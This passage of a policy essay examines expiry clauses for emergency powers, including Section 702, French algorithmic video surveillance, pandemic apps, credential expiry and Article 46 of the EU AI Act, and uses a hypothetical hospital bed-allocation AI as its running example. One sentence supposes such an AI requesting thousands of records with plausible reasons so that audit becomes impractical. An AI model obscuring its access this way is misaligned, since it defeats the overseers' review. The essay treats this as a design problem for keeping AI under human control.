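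The lapse also strengthened the position of legislators who want reform. In the November elections Democrats won majorities in both houses, starting in January 2027. Himes, who supports the programme and expects to chair the Intelligence Committee, urged Congress to renew it before then because "it's going to be a very different 702" if the new Congress writes it (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has sought a warrant requirement for years, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The programme's supporters could have ignored him if Section 702 had been permanent.

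The end of the carry-over period is therefore a second deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service, after 17 March 2027 the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the account or phone line to be monitored. The government presumably could not obtain such orders for nearly 350,000 targets, so most of the collection would have to stop or move to another legal basis.

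On 6 June, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They asked him to have the agencies identify the targets they might lose and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. An executive order needs no vote in Congress and need not have an end date. A power-holder that loses a power with an expiry clause may therefore replace it with a power that doesn't expire.

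### How much scrutiny renewal brought

Renewal votes have forced some changes in how the FBI uses Section 702 data. When Congress extended Section 702 in 2024, it wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searches into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports FBI statistics showing that searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The fall is large enough that the scrutiny probably had some effect, but the figures don't show how much was due to the new law and how much to changes the FBI was making anyway, perhaps because it knew a renewal vote was coming. The figures also include only what the FBI records as a search.

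The quality of that record became an issue in 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling* (2026), the court objected in a March ruling to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and written justifications that the 2024 law requires. The ruling is still secret, so this account relies on press reports. Eight days after the ruling, the government issued a fact sheet that credited the FBI with 98.9% compliance on searches for Americans and did not mention the court's findings. The government had until 13 September to declassify the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. On 26 October, two Democratic senators complained that it had done neither and accused the administration of hoping to win renewal while Congress and the public were "in the dark".

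Members of the intelligence committees can read secret rulings, and Wyden warned his colleagues in April that the court had found "major compliance problems". But most legislators, and all voters, had to judge the programme on the evidence that the power-holder released.

Politicians also used the deadlines to bargain over unrelated subjects. Within three months, House Republicans tied renewal to a ban on digital currency, Democrats tied it to the choice of an acting director, and President Trump said that he would not approve it without his elections bill. An expiry date guarantees that a power will get attention on a certain day, but not that anyone will review how it has worked.

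### Attaching renewal to a bill that must pass

Supporters of Section 702 spent November trying to attach its renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence policy law that Congress almost always passes. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, described the plan openly, according to Baratta. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that attaching renewal to a larger bill was the only way to pass it in 2026. The Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress asking for renewal and warning that delay would endanger lives. They wanted action by 9 December, according to *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a commentary published under the pseudonym Locke Step.

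The choice of bill can decide whether renewal passes. Suppose that 45 of 100 legislators support renewal and 55 oppose it, so it would fail in a separate vote. Everyone wants the defence bill, and 40 of the 55 opponents care more about passing it than about stopping renewal. If the leadership adds renewal to the defence bill and allows no separate vote, the combined bill passes 85 to 15. This counts as an affirmative renewal even though a majority opposed renewing.

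Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) presents the opposing case from a coalition of 27 organisations, which asked congressional leaders on 12 November to keep the renewal out of the defence bill and any other must-pass legislation. The coalition argues that Congress should debate and vote on reforms openly. Supporters of attaching the renewal reply that Congress has too little time after an election to handle a contested surveillance bill separately. This has some merit, but Congress largely created the shortage of time itself, since it had known the expiry date for two years.

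Congress had still not restored Section 702 at the start of December. House and Senate negotiators were settling the final text of the defence bill, and party leaders were considering merging it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. It was still unclear whether the text would include Section 702. Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, doubted that renewal could pass before the new year.

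### Powers that lapsed, and powers that became permanent

Other expiry clauses have had quite different results. The closest American parallel involves three surveillance powers associated with the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, orders for business records, and surveillance of "lone wolf" suspects with no known link to a foreign group. All three expired in March 2020. The House and Senate each passed a renewal bill but never agreed on one text.

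Congress had also written a carry-over clause for these powers, but tied it to investigations instead of court orders. The FBI could keep using the powers in any investigation begun before the expiry date, and for offences that occurred before it. An investigation can stay open for many years, so this carry-over has no fixed end. The Section 702 clause covers far more people but ends on a known date.

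In Britain, a short expiry period achieved little by itself. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 within days of the Birmingham pub bombings, which killed 21 people. Its powers, including detention of suspects for up to seven days without charge, lasted six months unless a minister made an order continuing them and both Houses approved it. Parliament repeatedly approved continuations and passed replacement Acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The Terrorism Act 2000 then replaced the temporary powers with permanent ones. Members of Parliament could accept or reject a continuation order but not amend it, so a member who objected to one power had to vote against all of them. Critics of expiry clauses predict this pattern, in which a law passes quickly because it is temporary and then stays in force.

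By contrast, the great majority of the emergency powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 had ended by the spring of 2022. Parliament had set most of them to expire after two years, with a vote in the House of Commons every six months on whether to keep them. Ministers could have extended individual powers by up to six months but mostly did not. This is the only case here that fits the premise that nobody bothers to renew a power once the crisis has passed. But it was a fairly easy test, because ministers had imposed the English lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law that has no expiry date, so they kept that power when the 2020 Act's powers lapsed.

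France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Under a 1955 law, a state of emergency can last beyond 12 days only if parliament votes to extend it. Parliament extended this one six times, and it formally ended on schedule on 1 November 2017. Two days earlier, a new counter-terrorism law had put modified versions of its main powers into ordinary law, including searches of homes and restrictions on the movement of people the authorities consider dangerous. Parliament set several of these powers to expire at the end of 2020, but then extended them and made them permanent in 2021, so much of the content of the state of emergency outlasted it.

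### A change of who renews

Pennsylvania comes closest to showing the effect of a single drafting choice, because the state changed its renewal rule during an emergency. The governor declared a disaster over opioid overdoses in January 2018. The law then let him renew it himself every 90 days, and he did so for more than three years. In May 2021, voters amended the state constitution so that a governor's disaster declaration ends after 21 days unless both houses of the legislature extend it. The opioid declaration ended that August, after legislative leaders declined to extend it.

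Overdoses were still killing thousands of Pennsylvanians a year, but renewal now required the agreement of a legislature controlled by the governor's political opponents. The amendment is therefore good evidence that moving renewal from the power-holder to someone else can end a power, but much weaker evidence that it ends powers at the right time.

Texas applies the same principle outside emergencies. Since 1977 its Sunset Advisory Commission, made up mostly of legislators, has reviewed state agencies, usually every 12 years. An agency closes unless the legislature passes a law to continue it. The legislature keeps most agencies, often with changes the commission recommended, and has abolished or merged several dozen. The main advantage over the Section 702 process is that staff examine an agency and publish their findings before the vote, so legislators do not have to rely on the agency's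 own account. A 12-year cycle would be far too slow for an emergency, but a similar review could fit into a shorter cycle.

Even this system has a gap, because a governor can use emergency powers to override an unrelated expiry clause. In 2019 the Texas legislature failed to pass the bill that would have continued the state plumbing board. Governor Greg Abbott kept the board open by executive order, using disaster powers he still held because of Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

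### The drafting choices that made a difference

| Power | Who had to agree to renewal | What happened to the law | What happened to the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | Both houses of Congress and the president | Lapsed in June 2026 | Continued, until March 2027 at the latest without a new law |
| Three Patriot Act powers | Both houses of Congress and the president | Lapsed in March 2020 | Continued for older investigations |
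| British terrorism law of 1974 | A minister and both Houses | Renewed and replaced until 2000 | Became permanent |
| Coronavirus Act 2020 | Ministers, within limits, with Commons votes | Mostly lapsed by spring 2022 | Mostly ended |
| French state of emergency | Parliament, after 12 days | Ended in November 2017 | Partly moved into ordinary law |
| Pennsylvania opioid emergency | The governor alone until 2021, then both houses | Ended in August 2021 | Powers under the declaration ended |

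These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so the proportion that ended is weak evidence of how often expiry clauses work in general. The cases do suggest that independent renewal is necessary but not sufficient. Parliaments in Britain and France had to approve every extension and did so repeatedly, because the threat continued and their majorities usually supported the government. In the three American cases where legislators refused, they were in conflict with the executive or with each other. An expiry clause seems to work best against a power-holder the legislature distrusts, and rather poorly against one it likes.

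Legislators could renew a popular AI system's authority at every vote. Like the well-meaning official who kept extending the bed-allocation order, they have a real choice only if there is an alternative to the software.

The length of the term mattered less than drafters tend to assume. British ministers renewed a six-month power for years, and Congress used extensions of a few weeks to avoid the argument over warrants. A short term is useful mainly when it includes scrutiny, such as an independent review that reports before the renewal vote.

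Carry-over had the clearest effect on whether activity stopped. In both American surveillance cases, drafters allowed a whole category of activity to continue, so expiry had little immediate effect. A narrower clause would let the power-holder finish cases already in progress but start no new ones. When the bed-allocation order lapsed, patients would stay in the beds the software had given them, but clinicians would place everyone who arrived afterwards. The law could also set a deadline for the unfinished cases, perhaps 14 days after expiry.

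Drafting the expiry clause so tightly makes legislators less willing to let the authority lapse. The Section 702 lapse was politically possible partly because little happened the next day, but legislators who expect a hospital to stop admitting patients at midnight will vote for renewal whatever they think of the software. A short carry-over with a fixed end, during which the power-holder has to hand back the task, would reduce that pressure without allowing nine more months of normal operation.

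Requiring a separate vote would prevent the outcome in the defence bill example, where a majority renewed a power it opposed. This requirement is harder to enforce than the other choices, because a legislature can usually override a rule that an earlier one made in an ordinary law. Constitutional limits such as Pennsylvania's are more durable. None of these choices would have stopped the French and British parliaments from writing emergency powers into permanent law, and arguably nothing should if legislators have examined the powers and want them. A drafter can at least require them to vote openly to make the powers permanent.

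## Expiry clauses for software already in use

An expiry clause ends a legal permission, but a running system also depends on credentials, data, connections and a contract. When the bed-allocation order lapses, for example, the software may still have working logins to every hospital's admissions database. The ministry and its supplier hold months of patient data, the ambulance service's dispatch program reads the software's output, and the supply contract has two years left.

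| What has to expire | What happens if it doesn't | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal permission | The ministry can lawfully go on using the system | The legislature, by not renewing it |
| Access credentials | The software can still read and change hospital records | Whoever administers the hospitals' computer systems |
| Collected data | The ministry can easily restart the system, or use the data for something else | Everyone who holds a copy, including the supplier |
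| Interfaces | Other services fail when the system stops, so their managers press for it to stay on | The owner of each connected service |
| Contract | The ministry keeps paying for a system it cannot use, and has a reason to find a use for it | The ministry and the supplier |

A vote in the legislature settles only the first row of the table. Data is hard to deal with because a supplier that has trained a new version of its software on the ministry's records still benefits after deleting them. A deletion rule therefore has to cover copies, backups and any model trained on the data.

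Interfaces are harder still, because no single body controls them. If the software starts with three connections and other services add two a month, it will have 27 after a year, and the owner of each will need another source of information before anyone can safely switch the software off. The ministry could keep a register of connections and refuse any new one whose owner has no fallback.

Contracts are easier, but the ministry has to plan for expiry before signing. If a supplier insists on a three-year term and the order lapses after six months, the ministry still owes 30 months of fees. At €200,000 a month, that is €6 million for software it may no longer use, an expense officials would not want to justify. A clause ending the contract when the permission ends would avoid this, though the supplier would presumably charge more for it.

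### Algorithmic video surveillance in France

Algorithmic video surveillance is software that analyses live camera images and alerts an operator when it detects certain events. France authorised it as an experiment until 31 March 2025, under Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. The software could look for eight kinds of event at large sporting, recreational and cultural gatherings, including abandoned objects, weapons and fires. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, for no more than a month at a time. The law banned facial recognition and any link to other databases of personal information.

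Transport operators and local authorities were already using video-analysis software before the Olympic experiment permitted it, and it was uncertain whether they could do so legally, according to the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), a summary of a French Senate committee's review. The data protection authority, the CNIL (2024), noted that police investigators had also been running software on recorded footage since 2015. That use can fall under separate legislation, so the end of the Olympic experiment would not affect it.

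The software is a borderline case of delegation. The law leaves decisions with people, because no individual decision or prosecution can rest on an alert alone. But the official evaluation, the Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), reports that the national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen video operators. The operators cannot watch most of the images, so the software, by choosing which ones they see, also settles much of what security staff respond to.

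Four organisations used the software: the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes. Between them they ran it 47 times, at about 30 events and on around 800 cameras, for a total of about €0.9 million. It performed very unevenly:

| What the software looked for | How well it worked |
|---|---|
| Intrusion into closed areas, movement in the wrong direction, overcrowding | Satisfactory overall |
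| Sudden crowd movements | Uncertain, because there were very few alerts |
| Abandoned objects, weapons | Uneven, and only Cannes tested weapons |
| Fires, people who had fallen | Very unsatisfactory |

The alerts led to eight interventions on the ground, seven by SNCF and one by the Paris police. That is a cost of more than €110,000 per intervention, although the Senate committee reasonably objects to judging the software on this number alone, since an alert can also help an operator rule out a danger. The software had less to add during the Games because so many police were on duty. The evaluators also had trouble estimating how many events it missed, because that requires knowing about events that no alert reported.

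The evaluators described the operational benefit as "limited but real". They found that the experiment, as designed and carried out, did not infringe civil liberties, but that the public had received too little information about it. They made no recommendation on whether to abandon, extend or keep the system, which they considered a political choice.

In February 2025 the Senate committee concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the software permanently or abandoning it, and recommended a longer experiment. All four users wanted to keep the software or at least extend the trial. The committee had some good reasons, since the software ran for only 29 days at the Games and most other events lasted two or three days. But an expiry clause is supposed to make supporters prove their case, and this reasoning let them continue the experiment despite inconclusive results.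 The committee's summary does not specify any result that would count as failure.

### One extension blocked, two passed

Parliament first tried to extend the experiment through an amendment to a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck the extension down. Article 45 of the constitution requires an amendment to have at least an indirect link to the original bill, and the Council found none, even though the software would have been used on public transport (Levain 2025, *Contribution extérieure sur la loi visant à sortir la France du piège*, a brief for the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net).

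The decision was procedural and did not find the surveillance itself unconstitutional. Still, the rule makes it harder to attach a renewal to an unrelated bill, as supporters of Section 702 tried to do. The French government had to find a related bill.

By then the original end date had passed, so the permission had lapsed. A committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, was still discussing its replacement, Article 35 of a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, in the parliamentary session that began in October 2025, so the permission stayed lapsed for at least six months. One deputy argued that the 2024 organisers had too little time with algorithmic video. On that argument, the software has to be in use well before the event that justifies it.

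Parliament extended the experiment to 31 December 2027, but that date was still more than two years before the Games in question, so a further extension was predictable. The government asked for one within months, with a new end date of 31 December 2030. It put the request in the "RIPOST" bill, a collection of measures on everyday crime that also covered illegal raves and nitrous oxide.

The Senate approved this in May 2026. Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* reports that Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, a Socialist senator, accused the government of making the system permanent in disguise and listed the tasks it had performed badly at. The year before, she had co-led the review that recommended a longer experiment. Laurent Nuñez, the interior minister, called the software indispensable and said it merely helped operators who had too many screens to watch.

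The article disappeared from the bill in the Assemblée nationale, and the government had to restore it in July through *Amendement n° 907* (Assemblée nationale, 2026). In *Sous-amendement n° 1012* (Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, 2026), Green deputies proposed keeping the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked. The house rejected their proposal.

Parliament adopted the bill on 21 July 2026, according to the local authority associations AMF et France urbaine (2026). On 14 August the Constitutional Council upheld most of it. La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien* lists seven provisions that the Council struck down, and algorithmic video is not among them. The extension is now Article 50 of the law, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The experiment was meant to last less than two years. With one interruption,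 it can now continue until more than seven and a half years after Parliament authorised it.

### How the experiment grew

Each renewal was also a chance to change the terms. The 2023 law covered gatherings, and the 2026 law adds buildings and places open to the public that are at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. The interior minister decides which places are listed. Başhoruz (2026), in *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST*, reports that the transport minister has mentioned the Gare du Nord in Paris, airports and Marseille's main station.

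La Quadrature du Net objects that prefects will be able to authorise the software for three months at a time and renew indefinitely while the threat lasts. The final text, published by the Sénat, goes further by applying the three-month limit only to places facing exceptional circumstances. Where the risk is permanent, the authorisation lasts as long as the one for the cameras themselves, which in France is normally five years. Prefects therefore don't have to renew every three months at those sites, and only the national end date remains. They must still suspend an authorisation once its conditions no longer hold, but that depends on someone noticing the change.

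The government justified the wider scope as a way to test the software in more varied settings before the final evaluation. It treated the finding that the first trial had produced too little evidence as a reason to use the software in more places. That may be sound experimental practice, but it would be more convincing if the government had also said which results would lead it to stop.

La Quadrature du Net calls the process a strategy of small steps. Its *Loi RIPOST, quand Nuñez attaque* (2026) recounts a precedent, in which police number-plate readers began as a two-year experiment in 2007 and became permanent through a ministerial order in 2009. The 2026 law extends the storage of their data to a year. One or more senators have already tabled a bill to generalise the use of algorithmic video. The Assemblée nationale's *Étapes de lecture* (2026) records that the bill was referred to committee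 on 12 May 2026, while the video experiment was still running.

The small-steps account leaves out what the expiry clause achieved. The government had to return to Parliament repeatedly, an independent evaluation published unflattering results, and one extension failed. The ban on facial recognition also survived both renewals. But organised users wanted to keep the software, and there will always be another large event to justify it.

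### Pandemic technology that did end

In April 2020 Australia launched COVIDSafe, a phone app that recorded which users had been near each other so that health officials could trace people exposed to the virus. Parliament passed a law the following month that covered the app's shutdown as well as its operation. The health minister had to set an end date once he was satisfied that the app was no longer needed or no longer likely to be effective. From that date the government could not collect data through the app or offer it for download. It also had to delete the central data store as soon as reasonably practicable and tell users to remove the app from their phones.

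The law also prevented other services from coming to depend on COVIDSafe. Requiring people to use the app to enter a shop or keep a job was a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Employers and venues therefore could not build procedures around it, and there were few interfaces to remove when it closed in August 2022.

COVIDSafe was an easy system to give up, however. Mark Butler, the health minister who closed it, said it had cost more than A$21 million and found only two infected people whom contact tracers had missed. His party had come to power three months earlier and had no reason to defend the previous government's app. The law also set no fixed end date. The minister whose department was responsible for the app decided when it was no longer needed, so a minister who valued it could have kept it longer.

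The EU digital COVID certificate is a better test, because governments and travellers relied on it heavily. From July 2021 it let people prove vaccination, recovery or a negative test when they crossed borders within the EU. The regulation had a one-year term, which the EU renewed once for another year, and it expired on 30 June 2023.

The certificate's design made it easier to end. A national health authority signed each certificate digitally, and checkers confirmed the signature with a published key, so the EU needed no central database of certificate holders and had none to delete. The regulation covered travel between countries. Any rule requiring a certificate in restaurants or at work came from national law and had to end separately.

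The design of the EU's certificate system remained in use after the regulation expired. In June 2023 the World Health Organization adopted the system as the basis for a global network through which countries can verify each other's health certificates. This gives the design a kind of permanence, but countries decide whether to join the network, and it doesn't require any European to show a COVID certificate. A ministry could likewise give up its authority while keeping the technology available by closing its bed-allocation system and publishing the code for others to use.

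Both pandemic tools responded to one disease, and people stopped needing them. The French software detects intruders and overcrowding, which will remain useful to a railway with or without the Olympic Games. An AI system that allocates hospital beds would be more like the French case, since hospitals are short of beds in ordinary times too.

### Credentials that stop working

Software can also have an expiry date built in. A system that assigns hospital beds, for example, has to prove its identity to each hospital's database, usually with a credential, a piece of data that works like a pass. The issuer can set a time when the credential expires. The database checks this time at each request and refuses any that come later, so the software loses access unless the issuer supplies a new credential. This is one way to build the last-step check that Han and Boyle propose.

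A shorter credential lifetime ends the software's access sooner once permission is withdrawn, but makes it more likely that a fault in the issuer will interrupt authorized use. Suppose the software asks for a new credential when half the lifetime remains. With a 24-hour credential, it can continue for at most 24 hours after the issuer starts to refuse, but it may lose access if the issuer is down for more than 12 hours. With a seven-day credential, it would keep access through an outage of three and a half days, but could go on assigning beds for up to a week after its permission had ended.

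The most important choice is who issues the credential. If the ministry's own server issues a new one on a timer, the system continues without anyone deciding that it should, as it would under a review clause. Website certificates show how easily this happens. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues them for free, gave its standard certificates a life of 90 days and encouraged website owners to automate renewal. Automation makes sense there because the 90-day limit is partly meant to reduce the damage from stolen keys. For an emergency delegation, an office outside the ministry would have to issue each new credential, and only after a vote to renew.

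Technical expiry can also fail dangerously. In December 2018 an expired certificate in software made by Ericsson, a telecoms equipment company, left customers of O2 in Britain without mobile data for most of a day. The network had about 32 million users. Nobody had decided to stop the service, and O2 could not run it without the software. Because an expiring credential reliably ends a permission, it is essential to have staff who can take over.

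It also blocks only the system that holds it, so the issuer has to know about every login the software has passed to other programs.

### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospitals have long had a small-scale form of emergency permission. Their record systems normally limit each clinician to certain patients, but an unconscious patient may arrive in the care of a doctor who has no right to see the file. "Break-glass" access, named after the panel over a fire alarm, lets the doctor open the record after seeing a warning and entering a reason. The system logs the event for later review.

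The safeguard depends on the exception being rare, but *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) found that it was not rare in a Norwegian hospital record system. Staff used the exceptions so often and so widely that Røstad and Edsberg did not think they could be called exceptions. Many of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative, and the log was too large for anyone to check for misuse. The study covered one system twenty years ago, and software can now sort such logs much better, so the finding is historical evidence of how an exception becomes routine but is weak evidence of the rate today.

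Suppose a hospital's staff open 200,000 records a month, 5% of them through emergency access. Reviewing those 10,000 events at three minutes each would take 500 hours, or the full working time of about three people. An AI system could make this review far harder, since it can request thousands of records an hour and give a plausible reason for each.

Røstad and Edsberg learned from the informative reasons in the log where ordinary permissions did not fit the work. Clinicians were using emergency access to do their normal jobs. If a ministry's software keeps using emergency access, officials should likewise ask whether it needs a properly authorised permission or should not be doing the task. A monthly cap on emergency uses would force them to ask, provided that exceeding it triggered a decision and did not lock a doctor out.

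### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies the same idea of acting first and seeking approval afterwards to whole AI systems. High-risk systems, such as software for triaging emergency patients, must normally pass a conformity assessment (a check that they meet the legal requirements) before anyone puts them into use, but Article 46 allows exceptions.

The ordinary exception still requires advance permission from a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. The authority can authorise a particular system for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health, but only after concluding that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. It then informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

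In urgent cases, law enforcement and civil protection authorities can start using a system without this authorisation, if they request it "without undue delay" during or after the use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all results and outputs. A health ministry is neither kind of authority, so it would normally have to request authorisation before letting new software assign beds. A civil protection agency could use similar software to direct rescue teams after an earthquake and apply for authorisation while the teams were working.

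Requiring use to stop immediately is far stricter than the American carry-over clauses, but it cannot recall rescue teams that the software has already sent out. Article 46 also mentions only results and outputs, not credentials, contracts or data that the agency collected as input for the system, though other laws may cover some of these.

Article 46 of the EU AI Act allows an authority to authorise the use of an unassessed system for "a limited period" while the conformity assessment takes place. The Act sets no maximum number of days, and the period doesn't depend on how long the emergency lasts. If the system passes its assessment, the exception ends, but the agency can go on using the software after the emergency is over. A legislature that wants the delegation itself to end therefore has to set a separate date.

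## Who declares that the emergency is over

Legislators set an expiry date at the start of a crisis, when they know least about how long it will last. A six-month order might let a health ministry's AI system assign hospital beds during an epidemic. If the epidemic ends after two months, the system keeps that authority for four more months without a reason. If the epidemic lasts a year, the order expires halfway through. So somebody has to judge whether the emergency is still going on, and the expiry date ends the delegation if nobody does.

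That judgement involves three roles, which may or may not belong to the same people. Somebody declares the emergency, somebody ends it, and somebody supplies the evidence for both decisions. In the hospital example, the legislature might start the delegation and an independent commission might have the power to end it. But if the commission's only figures on patients and free beds come from the ministry's software, the ministry still has a lot of influence over when the emergency ends.

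A terminating body can be independent of the power-holder in its appointment, its incentives or its information. It is independent in its appointment if the power-holder cannot choose, dismiss or dissolve it. It is independent in its incentives if its members neither gain nor lose when the emergency continues. Members of a commission that closes when the emergency ends have a reason to prolong it, even if the power-holder had no say in choosing them. The body is independent in its information if it can find out what is happening without relying on the power-holder. Judges usually have secure appointments and little stake in the result, but they may see only the evidence the power-holder gives them.

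### Rome, Rossiter and Ackerman

In the Roman Republic, the Senate advised that a danger called for a dictator, one of the two consuls named him, and he served for at most six months. Nobody could normally dismiss him, so whether he left earlier was up to him. According to tradition, Cincinnatus gave up the office after about two weeks in 458 BC. This system separated the power to start an emergency from the power it created, but relied on the time limit to end it. No other rule could force a dictator out when Sulla took the office with no time limit in 82 BC, or when Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

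In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the political scientist Clinton Rossiter compared emergency government in Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and set out criteria for keeping it temporary. One is that the people who hold emergency power should never decide when it begins or ends.

Germany, one of Rossiter's cases, shows why a formal right to end emergency measures is not enough. The Weimar constitution let the president rule by decree in an emergency. It gave the parliament, the Reichstag, the power to revoke those decrees, as Rossiter's rule requires, but it also let the president dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 the Reichstag revoked a decree that had imposed the government's budget. President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day and issued a revised decree about a week later.

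Bruce Ackerman, a law professor, proposed a way to make ending an emergency easier as time passes. Under the scheme in his article *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the executive can act alone for a week or two. Continuing for another two months or so takes a majority of the legislature, and each further extension takes a larger one, up to 80%. In a legislature of 100 members who all vote, the numbers are as follows:

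| Period | Votes needed to continue | Votes that can end it |
|---|---|---|
| First two months | 51 | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 | 31 |
| Each two months after that | 80 | 21 |

Ackerman also wanted opposition members to hold a majority on the committees that receive the executive's secret information, which would give the legislature some independent access to information. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of the escalating vote. An emergency there lasts 21 days, a simple majority can extend it for up to three months, and any later extension requires a 60% vote.

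With AI, Ackerman's scheme would make the vote to extend the emergency hard to win while people could still take the task back, an advantage he did not have in mind. The 80% threshold applies from about six and a half months. By then, a service that loses 5% of its human capacity each month, as in the earlier example, would have about 72% left, more than the 60% it needs.

But a fifth of the legislature could also end a delegation in the middle of a real epidemic, or threaten to do so to win something unrelated, as several groups tried to do with Section 702. The escalating vote also does not constrain a governing party that holds more than 80% of the seats.

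### The United States: a president who judges his own emergency

American law breaks Rossiter's rule almost completely. In the early 1970s a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, including the one Franklin Roosevelt had declared in 1933 during the banking crisis. The others dated from the Korean War, a postal strike in 1970 and a currency crisis in 1971. Together they let the president use about 470 provisions of federal law, some of which agencies were still using.

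Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers that rested on the old emergencies and set rules for new ones. Each new emergency ends after a year unless, in the 90 days before the anniversary, the president publishes a notice continuing it. The president therefore declares the emergency, decides whether to continue it, and gives the reasons for both. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has continued it. As a result, more than 40 emergencies are now in effect, by Rozenshtein's count.

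The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both houses but does not go to the president. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned a law that let one house of Congress reverse a decision not to deport someone. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

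Since this change, Congress has needed a two-thirds majority, rather than a simple majority, to end an emergency when the president disagrees. In 2019 the House (245–182) and the Senate (59–41) voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, but President Biden signed the resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

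The House of Representatives has also weakened its own part in the process. The Act guarantees a vote on a resolution to end an emergency by giving the committee 15 calendar days to report it and the full chamber three more to vote. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that no day for the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. The 18 days could therefore not run out. The House later extended the rule into 2026. In February 2026 a few Republicans helped defeat a further extension, and the next day the House voted to end the emergency used for the Canadian tariffs, although the president could still have vetoed the resolution.

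A legislature may therefore have the power to end an emergency but prefer not to use it. The members who adopted the counting rule belonged to the president's party, and a vote on tariffs would have forced them to oppose either him or many of their constituents.

### Israel: short regulations under a long emergency

Israel has been in a state of emergency since May 1948. The regulations that ministers make under it expire after three months, but the 1948 ordinance put no time limit on the emergency. A later Basic Law, one of the laws that serve as Israel's constitution, limits each declaration to one year. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, can renew the declaration any number of times and has always done so.

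The three-month limit did not stop ministers from using emergency powers for purposes unrelated to the emergency. Between 1974 and 1982 they issued 204 emergency regulations, all about labour disputes and economic matters. An expiry date on each order does little when whoever holds the power can always issue another. The hospital ministry would have the same problem if each set of instructions to the software expired after three months but the authority to use software continued.

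The Knesset is formally separate from the government, but Israeli governments depend on a majority there and parties can discipline members who vote against them. The body that can end the emergency therefore has much the same incentives as the government that holds the powers. The emergency also became difficult to remove because other laws came to depend on it, much as software becomes hard to switch off when other systems depend on its interfaces. When the Association for Civil Rights in Israel challenged the emergency in 1999, the government replied that it intended to end it eventually but first had to move those laws onto an ordinary legal basis. In 2012 the Supreme Court found that the government had made enough progress and dismissed the petition, though it was still worried about the effect of a permanent emergency on democracy.

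### Legislatures that ended an emergency

South Korea's National Assembly has forced an end to an emergency, which the Knesset has never done. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, claiming to protect the country from North Korean sympathisers. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the Assembly demands it. About two and a half hours after the declaration, while soldiers were inside the building, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to demand this. Yoon complied about three and a half hours later.

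The Assembly had most of the independence that the Knesset lacks. The opposition held a majority and had strong reasons to act, and members didn't need the president's evidence to judge the supposed emergency because they lived in the country. But the vote needed 151 of the 300 members, and it would have failed if 40 fewer had got past the soldiers and police.

In June 2020 Pennsylvania's legislature voted to end the governor's COVID-19 emergency, but the state supreme court ruled that the governor could veto the resolution, and he did. Voters removed that veto in May 2021 by approving the constitutional amendment that also introduced the 21-day limit described earlier. This in effect gave the legislature the power that Congress lost after *Chadha*. The legislature ended the COVID-19 declaration within a month.

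These cases involved distrust between branches of government, like the American lapses described above. They also involved powers that, unlike bed allocation, can be handed back quickly.

### Polio: an independent committee that keeps advising renewal

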